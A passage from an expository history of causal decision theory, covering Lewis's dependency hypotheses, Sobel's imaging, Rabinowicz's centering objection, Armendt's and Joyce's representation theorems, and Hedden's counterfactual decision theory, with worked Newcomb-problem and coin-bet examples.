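Lewis's version, published in 1981 as *Causal Decision Theory*, starts from a more abstract partition, made up of dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a maximally specific proposition about how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. Lewis illustrated the idea with a cat named Bruce. He can brush Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. One hypothesis is that brushing would produce loud purring, stroking soft purring, and leaving him alone none. Another is that Bruce would not purr whatever Lewis did. Each of the three acts has three possible results, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses.

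Both of the hypotheses just described include the counterfactual "if I left Bruce alone, he would not purr", but the purring depends on Lewis only in the first. Lewis concluded that causal dependence is a matter of the whole pattern of counterfactuals, and that no single counterfactual expresses it. He excluded backtracking counterfactuals from these patterns.

The expected utility of an act is then

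U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(AK),

where V(AK) is the evidential value of doing A when K is true. It may seem odd to find V inside a causal theory. But once K is given, there is nothing left to learn about how the things that matter depend on the act. Normally, all that A can still be evidence for is what A would bring about. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one hypothesis is that the million is there whatever the agent does, and the other is that it is missing whatever the agent does, so taking both boxes has the higher U by $1,000, as before.

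To deal with chance, Lewis let the counterfactuals in a dependency hypothesis be about chances. You may deny that there is a fact about how the coin would land and still accept that if you took the bet, the chance of heads would be one half. That counterfactual, together with "if you declined, you would lose nothing", makes up a single hypothesis K, to which you give credence 1. Lewis held that people who know a chance should normally match their credence to it, a rule he called the Principal Principle. So

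U(bet) = 1 × [0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100)] = −$99.50.

### Why Lewis's formula contains Gibbard and Harper's

Lewis proved that his formula gives the same results as theirs if counterfactual determinacy holds and an outcome O settles everything the agent cares about. Gallow's version of the proof also treats an outcome as an act together with a state of the world.

Under counterfactual determinacy, each dependency hypothesis K can be a list that pairs every act with the one outcome it would have. The counterfactual A □→ O is then true exactly when the true list pairs A with O. The lists exclude one another, so

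P(A □→ O) = the sum of P(K) over every K that pairs A with O.

In the cat example, nine of the 27 lists pair stroking with soft purring. Lewis's credence in "if I stroked Bruce, he would purr softly" is the sum of his credences in those nine.

Next, suppose that K pairs A with O. If A and K are both true, then so is O, by modus ponens. Since O settles everything the agent cares about, learning K as well adds nothing to the value, and V(AK) = u(O). (If O were only "I get home", K might also imply that I get home soaked, and the two values could differ.) Gibbard and Harper's formula multiplies each u(O) by P(A □→ O). Replacing that probability with the sum of the P(K), and u(O) with V(AK), gives

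Σ P(A □→ O) · u(O) = Σ P(K) · V(AK),

with the first sum over outcomes and the second over dependency hypotheses. The two formulas add up the same products in different groups. Unlike Gibbard and Harper's theorem about when V and U agree, this result doesn't require the counterfactuals to be probabilistically independent of the act, so it holds in Newcomb's problem too.

According to Lewis, his statement of Gibbard and Harper's theory amounts to one they had already given in Savage's style, in which patterns of counterfactuals serve as states independent of the act. He added to it by letting the patterns be about chances, and by stating the theory so that people who analyse causation differently could accept it.

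A Skyrms partition may be finer than a Lewis partition, since it specifies every relevant factor outside the agent's influence. In the coin case, it might distinguish a fair coin on a wet day from a fair coin on a dry one. Gallow also proves that this extra detail makes no difference to U, provided that each cell together with an act fixes the chances, and that the agent's credences given that cell and act match those chances.

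### Sobel and imaging

Jordan Howard Sobel set out a third approach in a long 1978 manuscript, *Probability, Chance and Choice*. It remained unpublished, and many readers knew it through the section Lewis devoted to it in 1981. Sobel developed the theory in articles from 1986 and in a 1994 book.

Sobel's theory is based on imaging, the operation that Stalnaker's letter had used without naming it. For each possible world w and act A, let wᴬ be a probability distribution over worlds where the agent does A. It represents what would or might happen if the agent did A in w. The agent's credence in S, imaged on A, is

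Pᴬ(S) = Σ P(w) · wᴬ(S).

Each world thus passes its credence on to the worlds that might result if the agent did A there. Expected utility is the average value of the worlds after this transfer:

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(w) · V(w).

The difference from ordinary conditional probability is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem. Suppose again that the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent is equally likely to take one box or two.

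| World | Credence | Conditional on one box | Imaged on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| One box, million missing | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Two boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, million missing | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on taking one box discards the two worlds where the agent takes both boxes and scales up the rest in proportion, so the million becomes almost certain. Imaging instead moves the credence of each two-box world to the one-box world with the same contents. The 0.495 in the last row goes to the second row, and the 0.005 in the third row goes to the first. The credence that the million is there stays at 0.5, and the expected payoff of taking two boxes is again $1,000 higher than that of taking one.

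In this example every world sends all its credence to a single world. Whenever this happens, imaging gives the probabilities of Stalnaker's counterfactuals. If v is the one nearest world to w where the agent does A, then wᴬ(S) is 1 if S is true at v and 0 if it is false, and S is true at v exactly when A □→ S is true at w. So Pᴬ(S) is the total credence of the worlds where A □→ S is true, which is P(A □→ S).

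Imaging can also divide a world's credence among several worlds. Half the credence of a world where you decline the coin bet goes to a world where you bet and get heads, and half to one where you bet and get tails. The bet therefore scores −$99.50. Sobel expressed this with a special conditional, "if you took the bet, then you might, with a chance of one half, win". He made the chance part of the conditional itself, whereas Lewis put it in the consequent. Sobel did not think the difference was great.

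Some of Sobel's definitions added the causal condition that let Frank give to charity without worrying about the laws of nature. Under this condition, if S is false, A □→ S is true only if S would come about as a causal consequence of A. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, objects that the condition is either redundant or harmful. If it excludes none of the worlds that would be actual if the agent did A, the theory is the same as Stalnaker's. If it excludes some of them, the weights no longer add up to 1, which pulls the expected utility towards 0, as in the coin bet.

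Schwarz points out that a whole world, including its past, is hardly a causal consequence of one act, so on a strict reading the only worlds left are those where the agent actually does A. Suppose an agent can take $1 or 50 cents and has credence 0.1 that she will take the dollar. Then the dollar scores 0.1 × $1 = $0.10 and the 50 cents scores 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45, so on this reading she should take the smaller sum. Schwarz doubts that Sobel meant this, and suspects he took the causal condition to be part of the ordinary meaning of such conditionals. The imaging formula avoids the problem because wᴬ is a probability distribution, so its weights always add up to 1.

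### How far the versions agree

| Version | What it takes as basic | What it assumes is determinate | Coin bet | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard and Harper | Counterfactuals about outcomes | The outcome each act would have | $0 if there is no fact about the toss; otherwise −$99.50 | Both boxes |
| Skyrms | Factors outside the agent's influence | The chances, given those factors and an act | −$99.50 | Both boxes |
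| Lewis | Dependency hypotheses | The chances each act would produce | −$99.50 | Both boxes |
| Sobel | Imaging | A distribution over worlds for each act, which need not be a distribution of chances | −$99.50 | Both boxes |

Lewis suggested in the abstract of his 1981 paper that the versions "have more in common than meets the eye". He called the remaining disagreements about dependency hypotheses "small matters". Brad Armendt, who gave causal decision theory a representation theorem in 1986, also found the four versions very similar in spirit, but thought the differences philosophically significant.

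The proofs mostly support Lewis. Where outcomes are determinate, all four versions agree. Where only chances are determinate, Skyrms, Lewis and Sobel still agree, given some assumptions about the agent's evidence and how imaging works. Lewis accepted that his approach and Sobel's would disagree if some acts had no definite chances of leading to particular results. He had misgivings about ruling out such cases, but wrote, "let us cross that bridge if we come to it". Joyce, who also used imaging, later argued that such cases do arise.

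### Where Lewis and Sobel part

Włodek Rabinowicz found another difference in 1982, concerning a principle called centering. Under this principle, if the agent does A in a world, the image of that world on A is the world itself. This is plausible, since if you took the bet and won, then winning is surely what would happen if you took it. But Rabinowicz proved that centering is inconsistent with two of Lewis's assumptions, that every act is compatible with every dependency hypothesis and that images sometimes divide.

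The coin bet shows why. If you decline the bet at a world w, the image of w on betting is divided between heads and tails. On Lewis's account of Sobel, worlds where the same dependency hypothesis holds have the same images. Since every act is compatible with every hypothesis, the hypothesis that holds at w must also hold at some world v where you bet. By centering, the image of v on betting is v alone. So w and v have different images on betting, when they should have the same one.

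If we accept centering and divided images, we must give up the assumption that acts and hypotheses are always compatible. In that case, the hypothesis that holds when you decline can't hold when you bet, so V(AK) is undefined and Lewis's formula gives no answer. Sobel's formula still works, because the worlds where you decline divide their credence evenly and the worlds where you bet keep theirs. If you think heads and tails are equally likely given that you bet, the total is still −$99.50.

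Lewis had an answer to a milder form of this problem, in which the agent merely gives AK zero credence. He said that a rational agent should never be that certain, and that a very small credence is enough for the calculation. That doesn't help if AK is impossible. In a 1986 postscript, Lewis replied to Rabinowicz by accepting centering for counterfactuals but rejecting it for images. If you bet and win, then for Lewis it is true that you would win if you were to bet. But the image of that world on betting is still divided evenly, because the chance of heads when you chose was one half.

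The reply is consistent, though it means that the weights Lewis used for choice can differ from the truth about what would happen. He also conceded to Rabinowicz a smaller mistake, which was to identify dependency hypotheses with groups of worlds that have the same images. Such a group specifies how everything depends on the act, whereas a dependency hypothesis specifies only how the things the agent cares about depend on it. The mistake was harmless, since the finer hypotheses would have worked equally well.

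Critics have since extended Rabinowicz's objection to a wider class of problems where Lewis's formula gives no recommendation. Some of them think it reveals a deeper difference between Lewis's theory and imaging. To calculate V(AK), Lewis has the agent conditionalise on the act, as if learning that she had done it. Evidential decision theory does the same, and Lewis only restricts what the evidence can bear on. With imaging, the agent supposes that she does the act and asks what would follow. These critics conclude that a genuinely causal theory needs imaging.

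Conditionalising has an advantage, however, if the agent knows something about the future that the chances don't reflect. Suppose a bet costs 60 cents and returns $1 on heads, the coin will be tossed whether or not you bet, and a trustworthy crystal ball shows it landing heads. The chance of heads is still one half. Lewis's formula uses your credence in heads given the bet and the hypothesis, which is 1, so the bet has an expected gain of 40 cents. If images are just distributions of chances, Sobel's formula gives an expected loss of 10 cents, and by that formula you should turn down a bet you know you would win. Gallow excludes evidence of this kind to prove that the two formulas agree.

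Sobel's formula would give the better answer if images could reflect how the coin actually lands. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, defended a view like this, in which the chances that matter for an act's utility depend partly on what happens after the choice. If an act turns out badly because of a freak accident, its utility in the actual world is low, however unlikely the accident was beforehand. The agent doesn't know which world is actual, so they must still average over the possibilities. Rabinowicz thought this view was philosophically better than the earlier theories, but acknowledged that its practical advice differs from theirs only in "some rather peculiar cases".

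## Joyce's book, Gibbard's later work and the dispute over the name, 1986 to 2026

By the early 1980s there were several formulas for U, but causal decision theory still lacked a representation theorem like the one Ethan Bolker had proved for Jeffrey's theory. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, there are credences and utilities for which the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Ellery Eells, who defended Jeffrey's theory, objected in 1982 that without such a proof there was no guarantee that Skyrms's version of causal decision theory applied broadly. Critics also thought that Skyrms asked too much of agents, who had to know which factors were causally relevant and outside their influence before they could choose a partition.

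### Armendt's theorem

Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, answered both objections by adapting a theorem that Peter Fishburn had published in 1973. Armendt's agent ranks propositions and lotteries over propositions, and also has conditional preferences, which express how much she wants something under a hypothesis. She may badly want medical insurance under the hypothesis that she is in hospital with a serious illness, but still not want to be in hospital under the hypothesis that she is insured. So a conditional preference differs from a preference for having both things together, which would be the same in both cases.

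An agent can even value an act under the hypothesis that she does it, or that she doesn't. One example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is 99% accurate and an agent who is equally likely to take one box or two.

| Hypothesis | Credence that the million is there | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | $501,000 |
| She takes both boxes | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| She takes one box | 0.99 | $991,000 |
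| The million is missing | 0 | $1,000 |
| The million is missing and she takes both boxes | 0 | $1,000 |

The value in the top row is U, and the value under the hypothesis that she takes both boxes is V. They differ because that hypothesis is evidence that the opaque box is empty. But once she supposes that the million is missing, also supposing that she takes both boxes changes nothing. Armendt counted a partition as suitable if, under each hypothesis in it, the agent's preference for the act stays the same when she also supposes that she does it. She can therefore find the partition from her preferences, without a theory of causal influence.

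Armendt's eleven axioms imply that exactly one credence function fits the agent's preferences, together with a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. With a suitable partition, Skyrms's formula follows. But the axioms require the agent to have preferences about every lottery, however small the differences in odds. For any two incompatible hypotheses, she must also value something more under the first than under the second, and something else more under the second than under the first. Armendt accepted that real people's preferences are not so rich, and took the axioms to describe a larger structure into which a rational person's preferences should fit.

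### Gibbard on decision tables

In the same year, Gibbard published *A Characterization of Decision Matrices That Yield Instrumental Expected Utility*, a paper on the choice of states. The paper examines when Savage's method, which uses the plain probabilities of the states, gives instrumental expected utility (U) when applied to a decision matrix (a table of acts and states).

That method misleads the student in the exam case if the states are passing and failing. It gives him the right answer with these states, assuming that studying would never make him fail:

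| State | Credence | Value of studying | Value of not studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| He would pass either way | 0.3 | 90 | 100 |
| He would pass only if he studied | 0.5 | 90 | 0 |
| He would fail either way | 0.2 | −10 | 0 |

Studying now scores 70 and not studying scores 30, as in the original calculation. The table works because studying has no effect on which state is true, and each state determines what he would get from either act. Gibbard and Harper had already used counterfactuals to define states of this kind in 1978.

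### Joyce's two kinds of supposition

James Joyce received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1991, with a dissertation on the axiomatic foundations of Bayesian decision theory. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *James Michael Joyce* lists Lawrence Sklar as his first adviser and Gibbard as his second.

Joyce opens *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) with a joke version of Newcomb's problem. In it, a "patsy gene" causes both bad decisions and an interest in decision theory, and anyone who reads as far as page 3 has it. Turning the page doesn't give anyone the gene, so a causal decision theorist who expects to enjoy the book reads on. Joyce thought causal decision theory gave the right answers in such cases but was "something of a mess" theoretically. He thought none of its existing representation theorems was fully acceptable.

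His solution was to treat both theories as versions of one. Let P(S ‖ A) be the agent's credence in S on the supposition that she does A. The value of any proposition X on that supposition is

V(X ‖ A) = Σ [P(S & X ‖ A) / P(X ‖ A)] · u(A & S),

where the sum runs over the states S. To evaluate the act itself, the agent puts A in place of X. Since A is certain on the supposition that she does it, the formula becomes

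V(A ‖ A) = Σ P(S ‖ A) · u(A & S).

This supposition can be of two kinds, and the choice between them is decisive. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, explain the choice with a well-known pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly right, because we know that somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is doubtful, because it requires that a second gunman was waiting. In the first sentence we suppose indicatively, adding the supposition to what we know. In the second we suppose subjunctively, imagining a situation that differs from the actual one only as much as the supposition requires.

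Indicative supposition gives P(S | A), and the formula becomes Jeffrey's. Subjunctive supposition gives what Joyce called "Stalnaker's Equation". In the Newcomb case above, the agent's credence that the million is in the box is 0.99 if she supposes indicatively that she takes one box, and 0.5 if she supposes it subjunctively.

People need subjunctive supposition to test hypotheses, as Elstein and Williams point out, so causal decision theorists did not invent it to get two-boxing. After an explosion, an investigator may ask whether there would have been one if a certain chemical had been present. Supposing indicatively that the chemical was present would not test the hypothesis, since she already knows that there was an explosion.

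Joyce's formula also works with any partition, unlike Lewis's and Skyrms's. Stalnaker's undecided smoker got the wrong figures when he combined having and lacking the gene into one cell. If he supposes subjunctively that he smokes, he remains undecided about the gene. His risk in the combined cell is then 0.125, and his overall risk is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.1625, the correct figure.

### What Joyce's theorem delivers

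Bolker's theorem does not fully determine an agent's credences from her preferences. Suppose she thinks sun and rain equally likely tomorrow, and values sun at 0.5 and rain at −0.5. In Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences also fit a credence of 0.6 in sun, with sun valued at about 0.58 and rain at −0.875. Joyce's theorem removes this ambiguity by also using the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely than others. Her judgement that sun and rain are equally likely rules out the credence of 0.6. If her preferences and judgements satisfy the axioms, they have a unique representation, again apart from the scale of utility.

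The theorem covers both kinds of supposition, so Joyce concluded that no purely formal reason remained to prefer one theory to the other. This removed an objection to causal decision theory but did not show that one should take both boxes. Joyce still relied on cases like the patsy gene to argue for that, because he thought it clearly irrational in such cases to give up a pleasure merely to get good news.

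Joyce also had to say what credences an agent should have under a subjunctive supposition. Lewis's formula requires a definite chance for each relevant result of each act, and Joyce denied that there always is one. In an example quoted by Gallow, you suppose that you had one more child than you ever actually have, and consider the chance that she would grow up to be a dentist. Joyce held that there is no such chance, because "the actual facts do not make any chance assignment reasonable". He therefore preferred imaging, which requires the agent to spread her credence over the possibilities but not to match it to a chance.

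Joyce still tied imaged credence to chance. The definite chances, weighted by your credence in them, set a minimum for your imaged credence in a proposition and another for its negation. Suppose you have credence 0.6 that the child would have a definite chance of 0.05 of becoming a dentist, and credence 0.4 that there would be no definite chance. Then your imaged credence that the child would become a dentist must lie between 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 1 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.43. If you are sure that there would be a definite chance of 0.05, your imaged credence must be 0.05, and if you are sure that there would be none, it can be anything from 0 to 1.

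So Joyce's theory can handle the dentist case, but only because the agent supplies her own credence. A defender of Lewis might reply that "have one more child" is too vague to be an option, and that the chances would be more definite if we specified the parents, the date and the circumstances. But it seems unlikely that this would always produce an exact chance of the child becoming a dentist.

Joyce let others define causal credences through chances or causally relevant factors, but he preferred a subjunctive reading. To evaluate an act, he wrote, is to ask "what would happen were it to be done". He added that for people who understand causation subjunctively, as he did, "the Stalnaker/Gibbard/Harper approach will suit one's fancy". However, he stated the theory with Lewis's partition in a talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009).

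### Gibbard and Joyce's survey

In 1998, the year before Joyce's book came out, he and Gibbard published a survey of the field, *Causal Decision Theory*. It begins with the prisoner's dilemma, played against a psychological twin. You and Twin are in separate cells, and each of you can inform on the other or keep quiet. Whatever Twin does, you will spend less time in jail if you inform. But Twin thinks as you do, so your keeping quiet is good evidence that Twin will too, and you would both be better off if you both kept quiet than if you both informed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper had observed in 1978 that this is a Newcomb problem for each player.

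In a note, the survey states that Stalnaker "originated causal expected utility" in the 1972 letter and that Gibbard and Harper "proselytize Stalnaker's proposal". Gibbard put his name to this clear attribution seventeen years before he told Adler and Weymark that the 1978 paper had buried its acknowledgement in the footnotes.

### Causes or counterfactuals

In 2013 Dorst called Gibbard and Harper's version "counterfactual decision theory" to distinguish it from other versions of causal decision theory. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Brian Hedden argued that their theory is distinct from causal decision theory and better than it. On Hedden's view, you should evaluate an act by the outcomes that would be likely if you did it, whether or not the act would cause them.

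In one of his cases, you want a window broken and don't care who breaks it. Someone else has just thrown a rock that will certainly break it if you don't throw one too. If you do, your rock will knock the other one aside and break the window, but throwing takes a little effort. Suppose the broken window is worth 10 and the effort reduces that by 1. Throwing then leads to an outcome worth 9, and not throwing to one worth 10, so you shouldn't throw. But if you counted only what each act causes, throwing would score 9, because it would cause the window to break, and doing nothing would score 0.

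The case shows that the common summary of causal decision theory, that an agent should weigh what each act would cause, is slightly inaccurate. It does not refute the existing versions of the theory. According to Gallow, Hedden accepts that they all advise against throwing. On Lewis's version, for example, the true dependency hypothesis is that the window breaks whatever you do.

Gallow replies that "causal" refers to influence. Your throw would cause the breaking, and you would be to blame for it, but whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks. Christopher Hitchcock had drawn much the same distinction in a 2013 paper. He argued that the "cause" in causal decision theory is causal dependence, which is a genuine causal relation but not the one philosophers study when they ask which of two rocks broke a window.

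Hedden's next case is a choice between going for a walk and sitting at home before dinner. You like walks and prefer cake to jello for dessert, but the dessert is already made. Hedden suggests that a causal theory would ignore the value of the walk, because an act doesn't cause itself. Gallow applies Lewis's formula to the case. Suppose a walk and cake are worth 2 each and cake is as likely as jello. Then walking scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and sitting scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. Hedden's objection fails because the formula evaluates the act together with the hypothesis, and so counts the value of the walk.

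His last case is harder. Let Q be the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A. You are almost certain the laws are deterministic.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | +$1 | −$10 |
| Bet B | +$10 | −$1 |

You are almost sure to win $1 if you take A, and certain to lose $1 if you take B. Hedden argues that you control neither the initial state nor the laws, so a causal theory must treat Q as fixed and recommend B, which pays $9 more than A in each column.

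Gallow points out that you can't take B while Q is true, so one of the four outcomes is impossible and B doesn't dominate A. He also argues that you can control the combination of two things without controlling either one. In his example, two photons are heading for a filter, and each has a 50% chance of getting through whatever you do. But the chance that both get through is 41% if you prepare them with matching polarisations and 9% if you prepare them with different ones.

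What U recommends depends on how we read the counterfactuals. Suppose we hold the past fixed, and let p be your credence that you will take A. If you in fact take B, then taking A would have required a breach of the actual laws. Q would have been false, and you would have lost $10. So

U(A) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

U(B) = −1.

A has the higher U only if p is above 9/11. If you are already confident that you will take B, the formula recommends B. That result is uncomfortable, but Hedden's formula has it too because it uses the same counterfactuals. If we instead allow tiny differences in the distant past, taking A would make Q true, and both theories recommend A.

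Gallow's historical claim, that all the founders accepted counterfactual formulations, is also well supported. Skyrms is the hardest case because he distrusted ordinary counterfactuals, but he said he could accept Gibbard and Harper's theory and Lewis's extension of it, given his own analysis of the conditionals. The founders did sometimes encourage the reading Hedden attacks. Lewis opened his 1981 paper by saying that the best act is the one the agent believes "will most tend to cause good results". Gallow treats such remarks as slips, which is fair, because the formulas that follow them do not fit that reading.

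Whether causation or counterfactuals are more basic to causal decision theory is still open to dispute. The theory needs counterfactuals that don't backtrack, and Gallow identifies these as the ones that hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't causally influence. If there is no other way to identify them, causation is more basic. But counterfactuals could be more basic if Lewis's account of similarity between worlds can identify them without mentioning causes. Later writers differ in emphasis. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, call a counterfactual model of deliberation characteristic of causal decision theory, while *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* treats the counterfactual formula as one interpretation of the theory.

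Hedden's real disagreement with Lewis and Skyrms is about chance. He is inclined to think that there is always a fact about what an act would lead to. But he argues that anyone who doubts this should also doubt that there is always a definite chance, which is the point of Joyce's dentist example. He suggests imaging as one option for such cases. His only complaint about Joyce is that Joyce "should not self-identify as a 'causal' decision theorist".

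Gibbard saw no such conflict. When he and Joyce reprinted their survey in 2016, they added a note on the methods that statisticians and computer scientists had developed for inferring causes from data. They wrote that in those methods "counterfactual reasoning plays a leading role in causal inference", as it does in causal decision theory.
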